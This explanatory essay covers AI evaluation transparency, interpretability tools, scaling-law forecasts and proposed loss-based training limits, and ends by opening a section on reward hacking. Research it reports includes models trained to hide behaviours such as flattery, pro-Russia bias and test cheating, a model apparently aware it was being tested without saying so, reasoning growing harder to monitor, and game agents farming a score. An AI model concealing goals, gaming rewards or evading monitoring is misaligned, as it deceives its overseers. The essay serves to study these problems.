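### Cotra's case for publishing the evidence

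Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks evaluators should try to make that last step possible too. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is premature to talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims, because most are too vague to confirm or refute. There is also no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Cotra thinks the field first needs much more concrete evidence, and that evaluators should publish as much of it as they can.

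Cotra accepts that readers will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but readers should not also have to trust the evaluators' judgment on difficult scientific questions. If evaluators report that a model's behavior was "not concerning", for example, readers need to see enough of the behavior to be able to disagree.

Cotra expects publication to help in several ways. Companies could learn enough about one another's safety methods to try them, which is hard to arrange privately because competitors face legal and social obstacles to sharing details. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from fast development than company employees do, could help set standards. The public could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to hire a friendly one.

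METR's report on its investigation of the Hugging Face incident included an appendix on methods, but METR did not publish its prompts or code. Cotra says that a careful reader's interpretation of the findings is still "about as good as mine".

That may be true of the findings in the report, but the investigation may also have missed events. If METR used a model to search the records, a differently worded prompt might have turned up others. Readers can use the report to challenge METR's interpretation, but they can't test for missed events or repeat the investigation without the prompts and the records.

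### Reasons to withhold information

Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive, such as information about computing and training. These reasons should be considered separately because they justify withholding different things.

The commercial argument for secrecy is strongest for the details of how to train a better model, because a competitor could copy them immediately and the company that paid for the research would lose its advantage. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business, but IBM has less to lose because it is not competing to sell the most capable model.

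The argument is weaker for information about risks. If one company finds a better way to detect deception, the public benefits when others copy it. A company may also be tempted to label an embarrassing fact a trade secret. Amodei has said that Anthropic could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavorable, and Apollo reports the same condition at OpenAI. Edwards still expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Letting evaluators comment on redactions is a partial safeguard, because readers at least learn that something is missing and whether the evaluator thinks it matters.

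Security is a better reason for withholding methods than for withholding results. A detailed description of a monitoring system could help someone get around it, but a company can report how many simulated attacks the system caught without explaining how it works. Evaluators also have good reason to keep some test questions private, because published questions can end up in training data, but they can still publish the scores with a few examples.

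### Secret weaknesses in cryptography

The argument from misuse faced a hard case on December 5, 2026, when the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies found them while testing unreleased models. They told the US government first, did not name the algorithms, and are withholding their methods.

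It is hard to argue that they should have published everything, because an attacker could start using a published method immediately, while organizations can take years to replace the cryptography in their systems. The discovery's commercial value hardly matters here, since the case for secrecy would be just as strong if a university had made the discovery.

Despite the secrecy, an outside body checked the discovery. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that it is new and valid and concerns algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026). The agency has the expertise to judge such a claim and doesn't sell AI models, so its confirmation is much stronger evidence than the companies' word, even though the public can't examine the mathematics.

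The companies also disclosed enough for people to act. They said that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Both companies brought forward their own switch to those standards, to the first half of 2027. An engineer can start the same switch without knowing how the attack works.

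But because the companies did not say which algorithms were weak, people outside a small group had to guess how serious the problem was, and Bitcoin's price fell sharply. *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (Bloomingbit, December 2026) relays a Financial Times report that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. The companies could have prevented some of the confusion by listing the major standards that remain safe, though each name on the list would also help attackers rule out a target.

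This example supports temporary secrecy about dangerous details more than secrecy about AI systems in general. Publishing the methods will do much less harm once organizations have replaced the weak algorithms, but there is no comparable date after which a company's training methods are safe to release. The British confirmation, as reported, also covers the weaknesses and not the models, so outsiders can't learn from it how much of the work the models did, how much help people gave them, or how often they failed.

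Confidential review also works better for mathematics than for most claims about safety. A few experts can work through an attack on an algorithm and establish whether it is valid. Apollo's assignment at OpenAI includes checking the claim that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' controls, which no single calculation can settle. The answer depends on which checkpoints, training records and conversations the evaluators see, and on how they interpret them. Two competent teams could reach different conclusions from the same files, and if the files stay secret, outsiders cannot judge which team is right.

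## What it takes to understand a model

Understanding a model can mean knowing how and why people built it, predicting what it will do on new inputs, or explaining which internal processes cause its behavior. OpenAI knew why it had created the reward that led to ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins, but it didn't foresee the habit. Its investigation also didn't explain what happens inside the model when it writes "goblin".

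### Kroll's argument about design

Kroll (2018) argues in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* that "no system is wholly inscrutable". People build software for a purpose, and somebody decides that it is good enough to use. Outsiders can therefore ask what the system was meant to do, which alternatives its designers rejected, and what evidence convinced them that it worked. When owners won't answer, Kroll attributes this to their power over the people affected rather than to the complexity of the technology.

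Kroll gives the example of a lender whose model learns that well-dressed borrowers tend to be more creditworthy. A reviewer can reject that model without following its arithmetic, because dressing well doesn't enable anyone to repay a loan. Kroll also wants people to measure what systems do in use. The news organization ProPublica did this with COMPAS, a risk score used in American bail decisions. It found that the score wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones.

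Kroll concedes that systems that learn from data are generally hard to understand mechanistically. But he considers building one without working out what it should capture to be a choice, and calls using inadequate technology malpractice.

This is a good answer to who is responsible, but it helps much less in predicting what a language model will do. The design documents describe how the developer trained the model, not the rules it learned. Developers can also test a credit model against its single purpose, whereas people can ask a chatbot almost anything, so its developer can't list every requirement or test more than a tiny share of possible requests.

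Full disclosure doesn't explain why a model gave a particular answer. *Can Machine Learning Provide Understanding?*, an article about cosmology, uses Kathleen Creel's distinction between knowing a program's algorithm, knowing how the code carries it out, and knowing the details of a particular run, such as its hardware and data. Olmo 3's published files offer all three kinds of knowledge, but not this explanation.

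### Predicting what a model will do

One way to test an explanation is to see whether it predicts what happens when the input changes. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this test in *Would this change your answer?* Their system collects 30 responses to each of many prompts and picks out unexpected behavior. An AI investigator then edits the prompt, collects new responses, and measures how often the behavior still occurs.

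In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B model misread a function called randomNum(max, min) while explaining a program. It said that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, but the function returns numbers from 2 to 11. The model made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the two inputs "a" and "b" without changing the calculation. Other names that suggest a range, such as "upper" and "lower", also triggered the mistake. Gemma apparently relied on the names instead of following the arithmetic.

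An investigation like this costs about $1 to $2 and doesn't require the model's weights, but someone has to notice the behavior and think of the right edit. Karvonen and colleagues warn that many of the written explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong, so they score only predictions about specific edits.

Asking a model to explain itself is not a reliable way to understand it. Researchers trained two small models to predict how edits would change their own answers, then trained each on the same kind of data about the other. Each model predicted the other's behavior as well as the other predicted its own, so the experiment gave no evidence that a model has special knowledge of its own workings.

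### Removing a component

Researchers who do have the weights can look for causes inside the model. The simplest method is ablation, which means disabling a component to see what changes. It takes a model, a set of prompts and a way to score the behavior:

1. Choose a narrow task. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary".
2. Run the model normally and record how much more probability it gives to "Mary" than to "John".
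3. Run it again with one component's output replaced by zero, by its average value, or by its output on a different sentence.
4. Repeat this for the other components and compare the scores.

The result is a list of the components that matter most for this task, but it doesn't show what each one does. The list can also be wrong. It may leave out a component the model uses, because another can do the same job when that one is removed. It may also include a component that contributes little to the task, because the replacement value disrupted the rest of the network and lowered the score.

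A useful check is to run the experiment in reverse. The researcher starts with a sentence that produces the wrong name, replaces one component's output with its output from the original sentence, and sees whether the model now produces the right name.

### Tracing behavior to training examples

Ablation locates a cause in the finished model, but a developer who wants to prevent a problem also needs to know which training data produced it. Data attribution ranks training examples by how much they contributed to a particular behavior of the model. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey several versions of this method in *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

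The most direct way to trace a model's answer to its training data is to search for matching text. The tool OLMoTrace looks for the longest stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the model's training data. A match shows that the training data contained the text, but not that the model would have answered differently without it.

Another version, TracIn, estimates influence from the training rule. When the model trains on an example z, the rule changes the weights by −η∇L(z). To a first approximation, this lowers the error on some other text q by

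η ∇L(z) · ∇L(q)

The dot means multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding the results. Suppose a model had only two weights, with ∇L(z) = (2, 1) and ∇L(q) = (1, 3). The product is 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5, so with a learning rate of 0.01, training on z lowers the error on q by about 0.05. If the product were negative, training on z would raise the error on q. TracIn adds up these estimates at several checkpoints, which is one use for the intermediate checkpoints that fully open developers release.

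The estimate is rough, because each training step also affects all the later ones. To test it, a researcher can remove the highest-ranked examples, retrain the model, and see whether the behavior disappears. This is practical for a short fine-tuning run but rarely for pretraining. It also requires the training data, which outsiders don't have for closed models or most open-weight ones.

### Finding features and circuits

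Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a model's internal processes. It starts from activations, the numbers that a model computes as it processes an input. Researchers hoped that each neuron, or processing unit, would stand for one recognizable thing, but many didn't seem to. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons stores several unrelated concepts in the same ones. Researchers therefore began looking for features, which are patterns across many neurons that each represent one concept. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that rewrites the activations x as a combination of features. It is trained to minimize

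‖x − Df‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

Here f lists how strongly each feature is present, and D lists the pattern of activations for each feature. The first term penalizes a poor reconstruction of x. The second pushes most features to zero, so that only a few explain any given input, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. A person or another model then labels each feature after reading the passages where it is strongest.

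A circuit is a group of components or features, with the connections between them, that together carry out a task. Wang and colleagues traced the circuit that a small model uses for the sentence about Mary and John. Roughly, some components detect that "John" appears twice, and others copy the name that appears only once.

Researchers test such explanations by changing a feature and checking whether the behavior changes as expected. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a preliminary experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly. When the team added a sentence suggesting that the user meant harm, accuracy fell to 48.1 percent, roughly chance. The team found that harm-detection features interacted with a refusal feature, which kept the model from attending to the correct answer. Suppressing the refusal feature alone brought accuracy back to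 93 percent.

The change recovered about 58 of the 67 lost answers, which is good evidence that the feature causes most of the effect. About nine remain unexplained, and the result doesn't establish that "refusal" accurately describes what the feature does in other settings.

### Searching for a hidden objective

Experiments on known behavior don't show whether these tools would help someone find a problem they hadn't been told about. In 2025, Marks and colleagues tested this by training a model to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective involved reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that searched for the objective found it.

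People can't repeat such a search once they know the answer, and four teams are too few to compare many tools. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the people with an AI agent and the single model with 56. Each of the 56 was a copy of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviors. These included flattering users and subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half the copies learned their behavior from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The team then trained all of them not to admit to the behavior, using two methods of different strength.

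The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and write the model's instructions. In most tests it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. The team ran each combination of model and tool 16 times.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that writes many passages for the target to continue | 58.0% |
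| Chat, plus a helper that gets the target to write the user's side of conversations | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper that writes the opening words of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus transcripts from an automated tester called Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a change to the activations meant to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't look inside the model. Tools that use activations helped with some of the easier models, raising the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models given the stronger training against admissions, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall. On a model that was skeptical of AI regulation, they raised the agent's successes from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16, but with three other tools it succeeded 14 or 15 times.

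Some tools misled the agent. The change meant to increase honesty often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating them. In other cases, the agent didn't use the evidence it had. In a model that cheated on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding.

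These results depend partly on the agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a better agent might have done more with the same evidence. The test is also easier than a real search in some ways, because the agent knew there was something to find and had ten guesses. Sheshadri and colleagues say that behavior implanted by narrow fine-tuning may also leave clearer traces than behavior that develops gradually during ordinary training.

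### Where interpretability stands in late 2026

Anthropic has largely moved away from trying to explain a whole model. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team used to focus on breaking models into understandable parts and describing how those parts produce behavior. The team now prioritizes work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside new research that describes models at different levels of detail. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, saying it would choose practical problems and measure its progress on them.

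Lindsey gives two main practical reasons for understanding models. The first is that developers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before answering, and this may be getting less reliable. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The second is that Claude and other AI systems have done things their developers didn't want, including attacking real computer systems, and investigators need to find out why.

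The newer tools are easier to use than a circuit diagram. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe activations in writing and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. Both models are rewarded when the reconstruction matches the original activations. During Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions pointed to cases where the model apparently believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The training doesn't directly reward true or even readable descriptions, so the team checked its findings with other methods.

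Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes improvements to the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its calculation. In the team's tests, the new version more reliably detected the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

It is less clear that such tools help people predict behavior. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked whether the edit would change the behavior. They then let it use a sparse autoencoder, natural-language descriptions of the activations, or a model trained to answer questions about activations. None of the three improved its predictions or those of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Karvonen and several of his colleagues had helped develop two of the three tools, so they had little reason to want this result.

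The tools' output usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behavior, but almost never linked them. Among edits that did change the behavior, the natural-language descriptions included the causal connection in only 0.6 percent of cases. The activations may not contain this information, or better tools might be able to extract it. The test excluded any method that changes the model's activations, because that would come close to running the experiment itself, so the results aren't evidence against interventions like the one on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

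### Whether partial explanations mislead

Skeptics worry that an incomplete explanation can be worse than none, because people may trust it in situations where it fails. Their best evidence comes from research on circuits. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that replacing the examples used to find a circuit with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) points out that several incompatible explanations may pass the same tests, and that researchers often publish one without estimating how uncertain it is.

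To test a circuit, researchers usually keep it, replace the signals from the rest of the model, and check that the behavior remains. But this puts the circuit in conditions that would never occur in normal use. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, made small changes to known circuits and found that the test can rank a circuit above another of the same size that reproduces the model's behavior better.

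*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) reports that most of the circuits it examined preserved a model's correct answers but didn't adequately account for its mistakes. This may be the most worrying finding for safety, because someone with such a circuit would understand the model best when it was working properly. Most successful explanations also come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs, according to *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), while companies increasingly use models as agents for long and varied tasks.

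One reply is that researchers have been using the wrong parts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the field misread the early evidence for superposition. Much of that evidence came from an image model in which almost none of the last layer's neurons made sense. Cammarata reports that after ordinary improvements to the network's design, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of them are easy to interpret. He believes, as a working hypothesis, that people can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of weights.

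If he is right, researchers can study a model directly instead of relying on a second network's approximation of it. They would still have to work out how millions of neurons combine to produce an answer, and critics of circuits find those combinations unreliable.

An explanation can be useful without being complete, as long as someone has measured how well it works for a particular job. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used individual neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. A developer can decide from those results whether to use the neurons, without working out what each one means.

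This reply works only where there are known answers to measure against, and developers most want interpretability where there are none. When a tool suggests that a model privately believed it was being tested, no edit to the prompt can fully confirm it. Karvonen and colleagues note that Anthropic's reports usually hedge such findings. They also found that, in four published cases where natural-language descriptions had suggested a cause, Claude Opus could guess the cause from an account of the behavior alone. In one case, a model answered an English question in Russian because someone had translated the questions in its training data into English but left the answers in the original language. The tool had pointed to the right cause, but an investigator might have thought of it without the tool and could have confirmed it by looking at the data.

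## Predicting abilities from the scale of training

Interpretability tools need a trained model, but developers can make some forecasts before training starts. They can use a model's planned size and the amount of training text to predict, often very accurately, how well it will guess the next token. It is much harder to predict which tasks the model will be able to do.

### Measuring prediction error

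Researchers call a model's average error in guessing text its loss, or log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given "I really like", the model assigns "chocolate" a probability p. The loss for that token is −ln p, which is 0.69 if p is 50 percent and 4.61 if p is 1 percent. The model's loss is the average over every token in a text, usually one that the developer kept out of training.

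### A formula for loss

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind, with between 70 million and 16 billion weights, and fitted this formula to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of weights, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data, because even a perfect model can't predict how every sentence will continue. The second term is the extra loss from a limited number of weights, and the third is the extra loss from a limited amount of training text. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from training runs.

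Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusions by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. With their published constants (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34, β = 0.28), the formula gives

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(70 billion)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 trillion)^0.28

L ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

A loss of 1.94 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 14 percent.

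Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. A 2020 study by Jared Kaplan and colleagues implied that a developer with ten times the computing power should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow by the same factor, about 3.2. They attributed the difference partly to the earlier study using the same learning-rate schedule for every run, which made training on less text look worse than it was. Chinchilla, trained with the same computing budget as DeepMind's 280-billion-weight Gopher, did better on most tests.

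The advice was sound, but the published constants were unreliable. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) didn't have the original results, so in *Chinchilla Scaling* they reconstructed 240 of them from the positions and colors of the dots in a chart. The published formula fit these points badly, and its error range was so narrow that justifying it would have taken about 600,000 training runs. DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. One of DeepMind's lead researchers then confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged a quantity it should have summed. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the fit worse still.

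With the corrected constants (E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478, β = 0.3658), Chinchilla's predicted loss is 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075, or about 1.97. This is close to the total from the original constants, but the term for limited text is less than half as large, so the corrected formula predicts a smaller gain from more text. The best ratio for a model like Chinchilla is about 70 tokens per weight with the original constants and about 20, the ratio Chinchilla used, with the corrected ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the corrected ratio barely changes as computing grows, because α and β are nearly equal.

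Forecasts become less reliable the further they are from the runs used to fit the formula. The corrected version implies that 170 times Chinchilla's computing, used at the same ratio, would lower the loss only to about 1.88, but no run in the original data was close to that size. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the formula on runs larger than those used to fit it, and found that the predictions got worse as the gap in computing grew.

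Long extrapolations can still succeed. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a highly accurate prediction of GPT-4's final loss on some of the company's own code, based on models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4. The small models were trained by the same method as GPT-4, which is probably an important reason the prediction worked.

### Surprising abilities

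Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic contrasted loss with ability in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), using three-digit addition as one example. Loss improved smoothly as versions of GPT-3 got larger, but versions with fewer than 6 billion weights almost never added correctly. The 13-billion version was right less than 10 percent of the time, and the full model, with 175 billion weights, was right about 80 percent of the time.

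*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models don't have it and larger ones do, so nobody can predict it simply by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

Average loss can't show where an improvement will appear. Hoffmann and colleagues compared Chinchilla with Gopher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Chinchilla's average was more than 7 points higher. In anatomy it scored 70.4 percent against Gopher's 56.3, but in college mathematics it scored 32 against 37. (The mathematics section has only 100 questions, so that fall could be chance.)

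A model with higher loss can even be more accurate than one with lower loss. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions. The first gives its preferred answer a probability of 60 percent and is right 70 percent of the time, for a loss of 0.63. The second gives its preferred answer a probability of 99 percent and is right 80 percent of the time. Its loss is higher, at 0.93, because the loss function heavily penalizes confident wrong answers. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves more generally that if a more confident model's gain in accuracy is too small, comparing losses will favor the less accurate model.

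### Are the jumps real?

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of the apparent jumps in ability come from how answers are scored. Suppose a problem takes 30 steps and one mistake ruins the answer. If the model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it solves the whole problem with probability p^30.

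| Accuracy on each step | Chance that all 30 steps are right |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 4% |
| 95% | 21% |
| 97% | 40% |
| 99% | 74% |

When a task has many steps that must all be correct, a model whose accuracy per step rises steadily from 80 to 90 percent still fails almost every time. A further rise to 99 percent then appears to give it a new ability. At 80 percent, the model would usually score zero on a test of 100 such tasks, even though it can occasionally complete one.

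Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo found that more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules. One required an exact match, and the other gave credit only if the model rated the correct option highest. When they gave GPT-3 models partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic, the sudden jump in scores became a gradual rise.

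This convincingly explains many curves, but it doesn't make the abilities easy to foresee. A person who needs all 30 steps right still sees success rise from 4 to 74 percent. To forecast that, a developer has to think of the task in advance and find a way to measure partial progress. The forecast must also be precise, because a developer who predicts 97 percent accuracy per step when the true figure is 99 will expect 40 percent success instead of 74.

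Some jumps also remain after researchers change the scoring. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, describes experiments in which some runs learn the task and others of the same size mostly don't, depending on the random seed. The average over many runs can rise gradually with scale because a growing share succeed, but a developer who can afford only one large run gets one outcome or the other. The survey also describes abrupt reorganizations inside networks, which the choice of test score can't have caused.

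### Forecasting scores on tasks

Test scores are harder to extrapolate than loss because they have a floor and a ceiling. On MMLU, where guessing yields 25 percent, GPT-2 scored 32.4 percent and GPT-3 scored 43.9. GPT-4 reached 86.4 percent in 2023, but GPT-4.1 scored only 90.2 two years later. Understanding AI, a newsletter, notes that about 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a legitimate score can't go much above 93 percent. Scores change little near either limit, so a forecaster who has only those scores has little evidence to extrapolate from.

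OpenAI predicted GPT-4's pass rate on a set of programming problems with some success, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. OpenAI also reported a task on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

Another approach is to combine many tests into one scale. The research group Epoch AI does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which estimates a capability c for each model and a difficulty d for each test. The expected score is roughly

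1 / (1 + e^(−s(c − d)))

where s sets how steeply scores on that test rise. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score about 50 percent. As models master the easy tests, harder ones continue the same scale.

The index makes trends easier to see, but the trends change. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score grew almost twice as fast in the two years to late 2025 as in the two years before. The likely cause was the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that reasoning models brought a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. A forecast that extended the earlier trend would have missed both the jump and the faster progress.

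METR's forecasts were also too low. METR measures the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. It originally projected that this length would double every seven months. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* shows o3, Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max reaching the forecast lengths one to three months early. The gap then widened. At the projected rate, a length of about an hour in March 2025 would have grown to about seven hours by November 2026, but METR reported that month that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. METR now puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

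### Why computing power now predicts less

The formula for loss applies to one training method. A developer who finds a better network design or better data effectively changes the formula's constants, and can then get a lower loss from the same amount of computing.

This has become a practical problem for regulation. California and New York define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on December 4, 2026, that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer operations, often far fewer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a single training run,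 though computing remains extremely important because experiments and synthetic data require so much of it.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, worries that this undermines international agreements based on monitoring large computing clusters. A reply points out that "most" of the models is not all of them, and that the strongest may have taken more. The concern still seems right for any rule with a fixed threshold, because better methods keep lowering the computing needed to reach a given capability.

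### Should loss set the limits?

Loss reflects better methods as well as more computing, which makes it an attractive replacement for the amount of computing as a measure. Another argument for loss is that it summarizes a broad range of abilities in one number, reaches a ceiling more slowly than ordinary tests do, and is available before reinforcement learning begins. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on November 22 by OpenAI's chief scientist, made the case for loss and gave the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on code kept out of training. It proposed that developers agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI.

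The date when OpenAI's models will reach a given loss is much easier to forecast than the abilities they will have then. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is 0.761, so at the recent rate OpenAI would reach 0.70 about five months after that model. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

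The trend may be less certain than it looks. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of text. He also reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, suspects the curve's shape is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible.

Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but has three objections to using it as a limit. The first is that it misses what models gain from reinforcement learning. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article, gives these figures, with capability scores from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index:

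| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. But the same report's figures for seven Claude models from 2026, three of them unreleased, give more support to Pachocki's proposal. Ranking those models by loss gives the same order as ranking them by capability, except for one adjacent pair that is reversed. Loss seems to predict capability well when a company trains successive models in similar ways, but badly when it changes how much reinforcement learning it does.

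Kaplan also objects that a developer could make a model's loss look worse without weakening the finished model, for instance by changing how the learning rate falls near the end of pretraining. Customers don't pay for low loss, so this would cost the developer almost nothing. To make a model score worse on a broad set of useful tasks, however, the developer would generally have to sell a worse product or lie about the results.

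The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier because it can change a model's behavior in unintended ways. The evidence for this objection is weak. Across four recent Claude models, those with stronger pretraining scored better on an automated test for misaligned behavior, but the best scorer, Fable 5.2, was also the most aware that it was being tested. Pachocki has the opposite concern, that models with lower loss will be harder to monitor and better at recognizing tests.

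Loss per token is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's software divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. If a model gives a word a probability of 25 percent, its loss is 1.39 when the word is one token. If the same word is split into two tokens, the average loss is 0.69 per token, although the model is no better at predicting the word. Anthropic would therefore reach a shared limit on loss per token sooner. Measuring loss per character or byte would fix this, but the companies would also need to use the same text and be sure that none of them had trained on it.

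Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also track finished models' capabilities, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also wants more attention paid to monitoring and to AI's share of the work. These measures would catch a model like o3, which loss alone would miss. However, most are available only after training, and a capability score covers only the abilities someone has thought to test.

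## Systems that exploit an imperfect measure of success

Developers use scores to train models as well as to forecast their abilities. A score is more likely to mislead when it is used for training, because the model changes in whatever way raises it. ChatGPT's goblin habit, for example, began with a reward that was meant to encourage something else.

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what the designers want, such as a test score or a rating. Proxies are hard to avoid, as *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains with the example of NetHack, a dungeon game used to test AI agents. To win, a player has to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and return to the surface. An untrained agent almost never does this, so it would learn nothing from a reward for winning alone. Researchers therefore usually reward the game's running score. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring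 agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters.

### Why a search finds loopholes

Reinforcement learning searches for high-scoring actions. It does not check why an action scored well, and designers can forbid only the actions they anticipate.

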